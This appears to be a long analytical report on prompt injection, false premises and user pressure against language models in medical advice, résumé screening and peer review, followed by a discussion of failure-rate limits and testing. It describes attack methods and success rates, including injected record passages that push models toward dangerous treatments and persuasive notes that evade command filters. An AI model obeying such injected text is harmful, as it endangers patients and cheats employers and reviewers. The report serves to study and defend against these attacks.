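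Pavelle doubted that people would bother to trick the renewal system into improper doses, since there isn't much of a black market for statins, which lower cholesterol. But a patient who wants to avoid an appointment can hide a side effect without forging a bulletin, and no database will reveal the omission. The renewal system looks well protected against Mindgard's attack but much less protected against patients who withhold information. The Next Web cites Doctronic's own evidence that its AI matched clinicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but agreement in a structured evaluation doesn't measure resistance to misleading input.

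### Injected medical advice

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios in which a particular recommendation would be inappropriate or dangerous, such as an opioid for a tension headache. They ran each scenario three times on each of three small models, both with and without software that altered the patient's request before it reached the model. The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 altered dialogues (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 controls. In 75 of the altered dialogues, the unsafe advice persisted two turns later.

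The 94.4% figure describes older models, since the three tested were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which date from 2024 and early 2025. In October 2025 the researchers tested three larger models on the most dangerous scenario, in which a pregnant woman with nausea might receive thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in five runs out of five, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four out of five. None recommended it in the control condition. Five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as about half, and a single scenario can't show how the models would behave in others. But the result does show that the problem wasn't limited to small, cheap models.

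The researchers modelled malicious browser code that rewrites a patient's message without the patient's knowledge, which is a different threat from a patient who wants a certain answer. The 94.4% figure also combines two methods. In seven scenarios the altered message used the patient's circumstances to steer the model, and in the other five it supplied forged studies or guidelines.

In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) took 591 questions from the US medical licensing exam and added one passage to each patient's record that argued for a wrong answer. Of the eight kinds of passage they used, two gave the model an order and six tried to persuade it. Among questions that a model had first answered correctly, the added passage led Qwen3.8-27B to choose the intended wrong answer in 28.7% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024, in 52.2%.

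Some medical systems have several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding. Discussion helped only a little against a bad passage with Qwen, where the rate was 26.8% in one such system and 21.7% in another, and it made matters worse with Llama, where the rate was 60.9%. Every copy reads the same record, so the passage tends to move them all in the same direction. A second model that reads the same record is therefore a poor substitute for a second opinion. Most of a Llama team agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five records without the passage and in almost two thirds with it.

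Sakib and colleagues also tested seven existing defences. For one of the multi-copy systems, the best defence stopped both kinds of order. But a note that attributed the wrong answer to a team of specialists still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama, even under the defence that worked best against it. In one example, such a note changed the advice for a newborn exposed to HIV from preventive treatment to reassurance. A filter that searches for commands would miss the note because it contains none and looks like something a clinician might write.

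The researchers then took the cases in which a system had followed the passage and asked the same model to judge the passage against the patient's symptoms and test results. The model rejected it in 84% to 89% of these cases. The record already contained enough information to discredit the passage, and the model could use it when asked, so the systems had not reasoned soundly from a lie. This result is more hopeful than the attack rates suggest, but it doesn't extend to a patient who lies about the symptoms, because the model would then be checking one false statement against another.

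A model that follows an injected instruction does not always cause serious harm. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) graded answers from 13 older open models for clinical harm on a scale from 0 to 4. The share of answers that scored at least 2 could be substantially larger than the share that scored at least 3. The gap was wider when the injected text was in a retrieved document than in the user's own question, because more of the resulting errors were moderate. When Sakib and colleagues ran *MPIB*'s retrieved-document cases without a defence, 26.5% to 33.3% of free-text answers scored at least 2.

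*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) cites tests in which instructions hidden in medical images succeeded in up to 64% of attempts.

### False premises in medical questions

Users can mislead a model with a false premise without arguing for it. Researchers at Mount Sinai gave chatbots descriptions of fictional patients that included invented medical terms. The chatbots often described nonexistent conditions, symptoms or treatments in detail, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds*. Medical Economics (2025) reports an error rate of up to 83% without safeguards. *What the model knows but does not say* reports that models elaborate on planted clinical details at rates of 50% to 82%. A one-sentence warning that the information might be wrong reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them.

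A doctor who had never heard of a disease would ask about it or look it up, so a model that elaborates on an invented disease is not reasoning soundly from a false premise. But the study counts elaborations, which do not always lead to the wrong treatment, and the models it tested are more than a year old. We know much less about how often current models notice a false premise that would change a treatment decision, such as an invented allergy or a misremembered test result, than about how often they follow injected instructions.

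### Job applications

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that software can read but a person can't see. They found it in 2,030, or about 1%. More than 90% of these contained hidden skills, experience or other job-related content but no instructions. The researchers call both kinds of hidden text prompt injection, but only instructions can hijack a model. A hidden list of skills is a set of claims that may be true or false. Applying the researchers' percentages to their two datasets gives roughly 140 résumés with hidden instructions, or about one in 1,400.

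The 1% figure is approximate. Manual checks suggest that about one flagged résumé in seven was a false alarm, and the search may have missed real cases. The trend is also unclear. The paper's abstract describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, but in the dataset with the longest history, the share was between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% by late 2025. Some applicants were hiding keywords in 2019, before employers commonly used language models, presumably to fool simpler search software.

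These counts measure how often applicants try, not how often they succeed. To measure success, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. In the simplest version, all ten had the same experience, and one résumé contained an extra sentence that either praised the applicant without adding a qualification or told the model how to rank them. DeepSeek-V3.2 moved the applicant up in 86.2% of rounds after the praise and 85.4% after the order, by about four places on average. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, responded to the praise in only 7.4% of rounds but to the order in 59.7%. A model can evidently ignore empty praise and still follow orders, so testing only one may give the wrong idea of how it handles the other.

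In a second version, five applicants had ten years of experience and the other five had only five years. When one of the less experienced applicants included the order, DeepSeek moved that applicant up in 93.2% of rounds, by an average of 6.5 places. If the model would otherwise have ranked people by experience, the less experienced applicants would have averaged eighth place, so a gain of 6.5 places would put one of them first or second, ahead of people with twice the experience. Baxi and colleagues say weaker candidates can "occasionally" overtake stronger ones, which seems to understate the effect in this condition.

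The advantage shrank as more applicants used the same trick, and with DeepSeek it almost disappeared once about 80% of them did. This does little to protect employers at present, because if only one résumé in 1,400 contains a hidden instruction, an applicant who tries it will nearly always be the only one doing so for that job. However, the experiment covered one job and two models, and real screening software may remove some hidden text before a model sees it.

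### Manuscripts under review

Some researchers have placed hidden instructions in their papers in case a reviewer asks a language model for an opinion. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, notes that some commentators see this as self-defence, while ICLR, a leading AI conference, now classifies it as misconduct.

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers submitted to the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences, with and without a hidden instruction to be favourable. Among the papers that a model scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, they counted how many reached 8 with it. A score of 8 normally leads to acceptance. The table gives the range across three years' conferences for seven of the models.

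| Model | Released | Low-scored papers lifted to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 25.8–94.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0–7.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 62.6–69.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 25.0–68.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.3–4.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 63.3–71.3% |

The paper's text gives Gemini 3 Flash an overall rate of 70.9%, which can't be the average of its rates at the three conferences because it is higher than all of them. The difference is too small to affect the comparison. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were released two months apart, but their rates differ by a factor of at least ten, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee resistance.

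The instruction raised GPT-5.4's score by any amount in only 9.5% of cases, so the model's result isn't explained by its harsher reviewing, which gives papers lower starting scores and more points to gain. But this shows only that GPT-5.4 resists one blunt instruction. When Li and colleagues varied the attack on Gemini 3 Flash, moving the instruction elsewhere in the paper raised the promotion rate to 87%, and changing its wording had an even larger effect. An author who could experiment might therefore do better against GPT-5.4 than these figures imply.

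In earlier studies, the measured effect of an injection depended heavily on the control condition. Keuper found that simple injections could bring acceptance rates to 100%, but many of the models already accepted more than 95% of papers without one, so the injection could add less than five percentage points for those models. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), an injection raised the average rating across 1,441 papers by only about 0.35, to 7.21. This average includes many papers whose ratings had little room to rise, so it can hide large changes in the few that a reviewer would otherwise have rejected.

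### Loans, insurance and benefits

None of these studies tested a loan application, an insurance claim or a claim for benefits, so their rates can't be assumed to apply to those decisions. The hidden skills in Zhang and colleagues' résumés are the closest parallel to a false document, but nobody measured whether they changed a hiring decision. Shapira and colleagues found that models answering exam-style questions gave a claimed lookup result nearly as much weight as a real one. This suggests that a forged payslip might also influence a model's decision, but they didn't test that.

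A useful test would distinguish forgeries that contradict the rest of the file from those that don't. Suppose a borrower's payslip shows £3,200 a month and the bank statement shows deposits of £2,100. A model that reads both could notice the mismatch. If the borrower alters the statement as well, the file is consistent and careful reading won't expose the lie. Only a tax record or a call to the employer could expose it, so the model's failure to notice would indicate a missing check rather than poor reasoning.

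The test would also need honest files with awkward details, because people change jobs, take unpaid leave and mistype dates. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims contain a forgery that contradicts another document, and a model flags 80% of those along with 5% of the honest claims. It would flag 80 forgers and 495 honest people, or about six honest people for every forger. That might be acceptable if someone phoned the people flagged, but not if their claims were refused.

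Real detectors can do much worse. When Zhang and colleagues tested a general-purpose injection detector on 10,000 résumés, 100 of them doctored, it caught 87 of the doctored ones, but more than 99% of the résumés it flagged were clean. Two other detectors raised far fewer false alarms but caught only five and seven doctored résumés. Those two detectors search for instructions, and most of the doctored résumés contained only claims.

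## How low should the failure rate be?

Published failure rates range from 0.27% for fraud warnings to almost 100% for some models under pressure from a patient, but these figures don't establish what rate would be acceptable. A hospital, company or regulator could set a limit by weighing the harm the possible errors would cause, borrowing a target from safety engineering, or requiring the model to do at least as well as competent people in the same role.

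### Weighing the costs of errors

An assistant that decides whether someone needs emergency care can miss an emergency or send a healthy person to hospital. Suppose a needless trip costs one unit and a missed emergency costs $R$ units. $R$ is the cost ratio, or how many times worse one kind of error is than the opposite kind. If the man with chest pain has a probability $p$ of needing emergency care, telling him to stay at home has an expected cost of $pR$, and sending him has an expected cost of $1-p$. The assistant should send him when $pR$ is greater than $1-p$, which rearranges to

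$$p > \frac{1}{1+R}$$

The threshold is one in six (about 0.17) at a cost ratio of 5 and one in eleven (about 0.09) at a cost ratio of 10.

Suppose the assistant puts the man's probability at 0.20, and his friend's reassuring remark lowers the estimate to 0.12. At a cost ratio of 5, the remark reverses the decision, because 0.20 is above the threshold and 0.12 is below it. At a cost ratio of 10, both estimates are above the threshold, so the assistant still tells him to call an ambulance. The remark changes the decision at any cost ratio between 4 and about 7.3.

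A high cost ratio doesn't make the model robust, though. The remark reduced the model's estimated odds of an emergency by about 45%. At a cost ratio of 10, the same reduction would lower another patient's estimated probability from 0.14 to 0.08, which is low enough to keep that patient at home. Raising the ratio protects the first man but exposes people who look slightly less ill. They are less likely to be having a heart attack, but the higher ratio also gives more weight to each heart attack missed.

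False facts can move an estimate much further than a remark does. Suppose a benefits agency considers refusing an honest claim $R$ times worse than paying a dishonest one. It should then pay when the probability that the claim is honest exceeds $1/(1+R)$. A forged medical letter that raises the estimate from 0.15 to 0.60 changes the decision from refusal to payment for every value of $R$ between about 0.7 and 5.7, so choosing $R$ carefully gives the agency little protection.

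The right ratio also depends on where the model is used. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a triage test for primary care in Nigeria, scores models under three sets of penalties. Where hospitals have room for more referrals, the penalty for treating an emergency at the local clinic is 50. Where they are nearly full, the heavy penalty is 8, for sending them a patient the clinic could have treated. A model could rank first under one set of penalties and last under another with the same answers.

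A cost ratio weighs two kinds of error against each other but doesn't limit the rate of either. It does set a minimum standard, because nobody should use a model that does worse than a simple rule. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 patients with chest pain need emergency care and the cost ratio is 100, so that missing one of them counts as much as 100 needless hospital visits. Sending everyone to hospital would give a total of 950, one for each needless visit. A model that sends 190 people needlessly beats that rule only if it misses no more than seven emergencies, because an eighth would bring its total to 990. Seven in 50 is 14%, which few people would accept as a limit on missed emergencies, so the standard should be much stricter than beating a simple rule.

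### Cost ratios that nobody chose

Every model's triage decisions imply a cost ratio, even if nobody specified one. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) estimated these ratios using the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health triage study. They tested whether models miss emergencies because they don't recognise them or because they require too much certainty before recommending hospital care. The first problem calls for better medical judgment and the second for different instructions.

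They asked six models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, for the probability that each patient needed emergency care. In a separate query, they asked for a decision. Comparing the two answers across many cases shows how high a model's estimate must be before it sends a patient to hospital, and therefore how much worse it treats a missed emergency than a needless visit. A model with a threshold of 9%, for example, behaves as if a missed emergency were ten times as bad.

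The main analysis covered 576 cases, including 64 clear emergencies. The researchers used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well the models ranked the cases. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher estimate than a randomly chosen non-emergency. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The four models in the main comparison scored between 0.95 and 0.99. When the researchers added textbook cases and counted borderline cases as emergencies, scores fell to between 0.88 and 0.94.

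A model can rank patients perfectly and still miss every emergency. If it gave every emergency a probability of 8% and every other case 3%, its AUROC would be 1, but with a threshold of 17% it would send nobody to hospital.

In the original study, ChatGPT Health identified only 48% of the emergencies and needlessly sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital. In the new analysis, the other models in the main comparison identified 94% to 100% of emergencies and needlessly sent 12% to 28% of the other patients. Even compared with a model that identified 94% and needlessly sent 28%, ChatGPT Health would be preferable only if a missed emergency were less than about three times as bad as a needless visit, and few doctors would set the ratio that low for patients who might stop breathing.

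The models' own cost ratios varied widely, from a moderate to a strong emphasis on avoiding missed emergencies, and changed with reasoning effort. A hospital that reduced reasoning effort to save money could therefore change its triage policy without intending to.

Yamin and colleagues told the models in plain language how much worse one error was than the other, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, and this usually helped. GPT-5.4 followed the instructions closely even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially at the extreme ratios. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted with reasoning turned off. Stating the probability threshold instead of the ratio produced similar results. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will apply a ratio stated in the prompt.

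With reasoning on, GPT-5-mini identified roughly 50% more emergencies when told that a missed one was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, and needless visits did not increase. This complicates the explanation that the model simply had the wrong priorities, because lowering a threshold normally produces more false alarms as well as catching more emergencies. If false alarms don't increase, the instruction must have done something else, such as making the decisions more consistent with the estimates. The researchers acknowledge that the threshold doesn't fully explain ChatGPT Health's failures, because the product caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would predict at the same rate of false alarms. They suggest that it may not have used any single weighting of missed emergencies against needless visits.

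They also couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself. They used GPT-5-mini because reports identified it as the underlying model, and its decisions matched the product's published answers more closely than any other tested model's did. But the product's instructions and safeguards remain secret, and the version in the original study is no longer available.

Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, so an estimate of 20% did not mean that one in five such cases was an emergency. Given the models' own estimates, their decisions put more weight on missed emergencies than on needless visits, yet ChatGPT Health behaved as if it had the opposite priority. Underestimated risk may explain the difference. A model might send patients to emergency care when it estimates their risk at 10%, yet still miss many whose true risk is much higher. In that case, some of its errors come from misjudging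 risk.

A hospital can't safely apply the formula to a model's stated probabilities when they are poorly calibrated. Yamin and colleagues propose that clinicians review a modest sample of local cases and choose a cost ratio. Software can then find the threshold that would have produced the lowest total cost on those cases. This threshold corrects for estimates that are consistently too high or too low, as long as the model ranks patients well and the relationship between its estimates and the real risk stays the same.

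User influence can undermine that last condition. If the hospital fits the threshold to neutral descriptions and patients then play down their symptoms, the model's estimates will fall while the threshold stays the same. The sample should therefore include the kinds of messages patients actually send.

All 64 emergencies in the main analysis are variants of the same asthma and diabetes scenarios, so the high AUROC scores are also weak evidence about performance on other emergencies. The lower scores on the expanded set are probably a better guide, although many of its cases are borderline.

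If these instructions in the prompt can change a model's cost ratio, a sentence from the user might change it too, though the study didn't test this. When the man with chest pain writes that he would hate to waste the ambulance crew's time, he gives no evidence about his heart, but he does suggest that a needless visit would be bad. A model could leave its estimate unchanged and still become less willing to send him for emergency care. Yamin and colleagues suggest applying the threshold in separate software as an alternative to the prompt. This would prevent the user from changing the threshold, though the user could still influence the estimate.

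### Targets from safety engineering

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems and aircraft have long worked with numerical limits on dangerous failures. The main general standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines four safety integrity levels, whose limits in the current edition appear in Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026):

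| Level | Dangerous failures per demand, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

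The level a system needs depends on how much it must reduce the danger. In an example from IEC (2022), a hazard would kill one person about every ten years without protection. A safety function that fails once in every 80 demands (a risk reduction factor of 80) would reduce this to one death about every 800 years. That failure rate is within the table's limits for level 1.

If language models were placed in the same table, the 0.27% reversal rate for fraud warnings would fall within level 2. The 13.3% rate at which borderline answers shifted after a friend's remark would be too high even for level 1 if every shift were a dangerous error, but most weren't.

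But the limit depends on which column applies. A patient may ask about chest pain less than once a year, which suggests the first column and a level 1 limit of one failure in ten questions. The company that runs the assistant might receive 10,000 such questions a day, which suggests the second column, where level 1 permits at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. At that rate, the limit would be one failure in about 42 million questions. The two level 1 limits differ by a factor of about four million, depending on whether we count one patient's questions or all the questions the company receives. Intertek explains that the type of application and its own standard often determine which column applies, but engineers wrote the columns for equipment that protects one site, not for an adviser that serves a whole country.

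In aviation, the acceptable probability of a failure depends on how severe the outcome would be. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises manufacturers that a failure condition that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. The figure is one in ten million for failures that could seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and one in 100,000 for those that cause physical distress and possibly injuries.

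The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough arithmetic that British regulators did for Concorde in the 1960s and then adopted for other aircraft. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that system faults caused about 10% of them, or one per ten million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them.

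A health service could reason in the same way. Suppose it would tolerate one missed emergency in every 1,000 emergency conversations and reserved 10% of that allowance for mistakes caused by user influence. That would allow one in 10,000 for user influence, or one in 40,000 each if split equally among framing, pressure, false facts and prompt injection. These figures are invented, but the method usefully makes the service state its assumptions. Its main weakness is that all the later figures depend on the first, which for aircraft came from accident records. Nobody has comparable records for medical chatbots, because a patient who stays at home and dies may leave no sign that a chatbot advised it.

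The FAA also warns against relying on the numbers alone. Meeting the one-in-a-billion figure is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA counts several failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent.

These rules about single failures apply to language models better than the numbers do. A design in which one wrong answer from a model could kill a patient would break them, even if the model scored very well on tests. A design that uses a second copy of the model to check the first would also break them, because tests by Sakib and colleagues showed that one misleading passage can sway every copy.

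### Why users are not like random faults

A valve that wears out fails at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can estimate by testing many valves. If one valve sticks once in 1,000 demands and a second valve fails independently at the same rate, both will stick about once in a million demands. The IEC calls failures from wear random hardware failures and separates them from systematic failures, which come from causes such as faulty specifications, software errors and human mistakes. A systematic failure happens again whenever the same conditions occur, so installing a second copy of the same software does not prevent it.

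Systematic failures are common even in conventional equipment. IEC's slides cite a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which 44% of the failures came mainly from the specification. More than 60% were built in before the systems entered service.

The 2025 draft of the next edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* says that the probability of these failures "cannot in general be quantified". Developers can treat the numerical target as met if they follow all of the standard's requirements for avoiding and controlling such faults. Meeting the target for software therefore depends partly on how carefully people built it. A low enough failure rate in a language model test would not meet the standard without evidence about how the developer built and changed the system.

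Failures that users provoke are mostly systematic, with some randomness from how models pick tokens. They also differ from ordinary software errors because people can look for them. Suppose one job application in 100,000 happens to contain a phrase that makes the screening model wrongly favor the applicant 80% of the time. The phrase causes errors in 0.0008% of decisions, which would satisfy a very strict limit. If someone posts it online and 2% of applicants copy it, the failure rate rises 2,000-fold to 1.6%, even though the model hasn't changed.

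The engineering standards mostly leave deliberate attacks to other documents. The FAA's definition of the outside events that designers must consider includes ice, lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage. The IEC draft requires developers to consider malicious actions when they analyse hazards but refers them to security standards for most of the protection.

Users can mislead a language model by accident or on purpose, much as ice or sabotage can bring down an aircraft. A worried patient who repeats a friend's opinion usually means no harm. A health service could measure how often such remarks occur in its own conversations, so a limit on the average failure rate makes sense for an assistant that advises patients. An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV is more like a saboteur, so a limit for a system that judges claims should apply to the most effective attack that skilled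 testers can find within a fixed amount of time and money.

### Comparing the model with people

Requiring a model to do at least as well as competent people is appealing because nurses and doctors also sometimes give in to insistent patients, and a rule that demanded perfection could deny patients a safer service than the one they have. This standard also avoids the need to choose an absolute failure rate.

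Comparing models with people requires knowing how often people fail on the same cases, which researchers seldom measure. The physicians in the ChatGPT Health study set the correct answers but weren't tested themselves, and Yamin and colleagues tested no clinicians either. We therefore don't know whether a triage nurse would change borderline advice after a friend's remark more or less often than 13.3% of the time. The fraud study did test people, but they were ordinary adults, not licensed advisers.

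A fair comparison would give the nurses and the model the same cases, with and without the influence, and score them by the same definition of failure. The testers would still have to decide whether the nurses read written messages or talk to an actor on the phone. Nurses who only read messages can't ask questions or hear that a caller is short of breath. With phone calls, the test compares two whole services, which is more relevant to someone deciding whether to replace one with the other.

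The choice of whom to compare a system with matters as much as the choice of cases. The most defensible benchmark is a competent person in the role that the system takes over. This holds even when some users would otherwise have had no help, because a patient who receives confident advice about chest pain will treat it as medical advice. A patient who writes to an assistant at night might otherwise have called a nurse, searched the web or gone back to sleep. Comparing the assistant with a web search would set a very low bar, which a company could use to justify almost any failure rate. No existing service would meet the standard of the best specialist in the country.

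Human performance is also a poor benchmark where competent people disagree. If half the doctors would send a patient to hospital tonight and the other half would see the patient tomorrow, a 1% limit on wrong answers has no clear meaning. A tester can still set a limit on how often irrelevant remarks change the model's answer.

A model with the same average failure rate as people can still be more dangerous, because it repeats its mistakes. Suppose 20,000 patients a year use a certain reassuring phrase, and the nurses who answer them each have an independent 5% chance of being misled by it. About 1,000 patients will get bad advice each year, and the number will rarely differ from that by more than about 60. Now suppose one model answers all the patients, and there is a 5% chance that its latest update makes it fail every time it reads the phrase. The expected number is still 1,000 a year,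 but all 20,000 patients get bad advice in one year out of 20 and none do in the rest.

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, and so do nurses, who share training and protocols. But when a model repeats its mistakes, patients also lose the protection of a second opinion. A patient who doubts one nurse can call again and will probably reach another, but asking the same model again may produce the same mistake.

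However, a company can correct a repeated mistake everywhere at once, which no health service can do with its staff. This helps only if the company finds the mistake early. If it looks at complaints once a year, all 20,000 patients could get the bad advice first. If it checks a sample of conversations every week and withdraws the update after two weeks, about 770 patients will get it. Matching competent people on average is therefore a reasonable minimum, but a model that serves millions of people also needs monitoring that can catch a widespread error within days.

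### Counting the failures that get through

A failure rate becomes easier to judge once we know how many people it affects. The number of failures that reach someone depends on four things:

$$\text{uncaught failures} = \text{cases} \times \text{share with influence} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{share not caught}$$

To illustrate, suppose a service handles 1,000,000 cases a year, 2% of them contain an influence such as a friend's remark, the model fails in 13.3% of those, and later checks miss 20% of the failures. The result is

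$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.133 \times 0.20 \approx 530$$

The 13.3% is the rate at which answers changed in the ChatGPT Health study, not the rate of dangerous errors. The other three inputs are invented, and none of the four describes a real service.

The remark would account for about 400 of the 530 failures. In the same study, 3.3% of borderline answers shifted without the remark, and putting that rate into the formula gives about 130 failures that would happen anyway. A service needs the 530 figure to estimate how much harm it causes and the 400 figure to estimate how much it would gain by resisting influence.

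The formula can also be used to calculate the highest acceptable failure rate. If ten uncaught failures a year were tolerable, the model could fail in no more than 0.25% of the influenced cases. If nobody checked its decisions, the limit would fall to 0.05%. Engineers use a similar calculation for the first column of the table of safety levels. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces IEC guidance, derives the permitted probability of failure from the tolerable rate of harm and how often people need the protection.

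The share of failures that later checks miss is probably the easiest of the four numbers to get wrong, because it depends on the kind of failure. Suppose a reviewing doctor catches 90% of failures caused by reasoning mistakes but only 10% of those caused by false facts, and the two kinds are equally common. The doctor then misses half of all failures, and the number of uncaught failures rises from about 530 to about 1,330. An operator who measured the doctor's performance only on reasoning mistakes would expect about 270.

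The share of cases with influence can also change, especially in a system that judges claims. If that share rose from 2% to 20%, the 530 failures would become 5,300, even if the model and the checks stayed the same.

The formula leaves out severity because a single total weighted by harm would let a reduction in needless appointments cancel out an extra death. The cost ratio does trade one error against another, but that trade is unavoidable for a single patient, because the assistant must either send him or not. The operator of a whole service can set a separate limit for each kind of harm, as the FAA does.

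In the illustrative service, the operator might tolerate 500 needless appointments a year but only five missed emergencies. With 20,000 influenced cases and checks that miss 20% of failures, the model could cause needless appointments in 12.5% of those cases but miss emergencies in only 0.125%. The second figure is a share of all influenced cases, most of which are not emergencies. If 1,000 were, the model could miss 25 of them, or 2.5%, provided that the checks caught 20 of those 25 in time.

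## How much testing would show that a model meets the limit?

The last example in the previous section allowed a model to miss 2.5% of the emergencies in which someone had influenced the input. A few hundred well-chosen cases could show that a model meets that limit. Showing that it meets a limit of one failure in 100,000 would take hundreds of thousands. No amount of random testing shows which failures a determined user could find. The amount of testing needed also depends on what counts as one trial, how similar the cases are and how accurately someone grades the answers.

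### Answers, conversations and retries

In the five-message test of patient pressure by Joy and Farhan, 21.9% of GPT-5.4-Mini's answers were unsafe. If each answer failed independently of the others, the share of conversations with at least one unsafe answer would be

$$1-(1-0.219)^5 \approx 0.71$$

Unsafe answers appeared in 50.3% of conversations, compared with the 71% expected if failures were independent, because they clustered in the same conversations. The average across all conversations was about 1.1 unsafe answers. Conversations with at least one had about 2.2 on average, compared with about 1.5 if failures were independent.

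One likely reason is that the input for each answer includes the whole conversation so far, including the model's own earlier agreement with the patient. Across all 20 models, 44% of conversations had an unsafe answer before the last message, and every later answer was unsafe too. Another likely reason is that some topics and instructions are harder than others, so a conversation with one failure is more likely to have several. The rising pressure can't explain the gap, because if answers were independent but later ones failed more often, more than 71% of conversations would contain a failure.

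You therefore can't tell much about how many conversations fail from the rate of unsafe answers alone. If 21.9% of answers are unsafe and each conversation has five answers, the share of conversations with at least one unsafe answer could be as low as 21.9%, if all five answers always fail together, or as high as 100%. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B had almost the same rate of unsafe answers, 34.7% and 34.9%, but failed in 63.5% and 78.3% of conversations. One unsafe answer can be enough to do harm, so a limit on medical advice is usually better set per conversation.

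Users can also start again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of producing the wrong decision, the chance of at least one in 20 attempts is $1-0.99^{20}$, or 18%. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, uses the same formula for software that processes a long series of inputs.

The 18% figure is for a model that has the same 1% chance of failing on every case each time. If a model instead always fails on 1% of cases and never on the rest, the figure stays at 1% however many times people repeat the same message. A test that runs each case once can't distinguish these two models.

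*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. The researchers gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. A large service may well receive 10,000 similar questions, even though hardly anyone asks the same question 10,000 times. The percentages don't apply to triage, because these were requests for harmful help, not decisions about a case.

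### The rule of three

Suppose a model goes through $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that the clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

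By the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The 95% means that a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through 3,000 trials without failing only about one time in 20.

If the testers decide in advance to tolerate a failure or two, they need more trials:

| Limit on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
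|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |

Developers must choose the column before they start testing. Rerunning a failed test until the model passes defeats the test's purpose, because a model exactly at the limit has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

Good models can also easily fail the smallest test. A model that fails once in 3,000 trials is three times better than a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to fail no more than about once in 30,000 trials. Larger tests that allow a few failures give good models a better chance of passing without making it easier for bad ones to pass.

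A clean test also gives less reassurance about future use than it seems to. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what someone with no earlier knowledge of a program should expect after watching it run without failure for a time $t_0$. The chance that it runs for a further time $t$ without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

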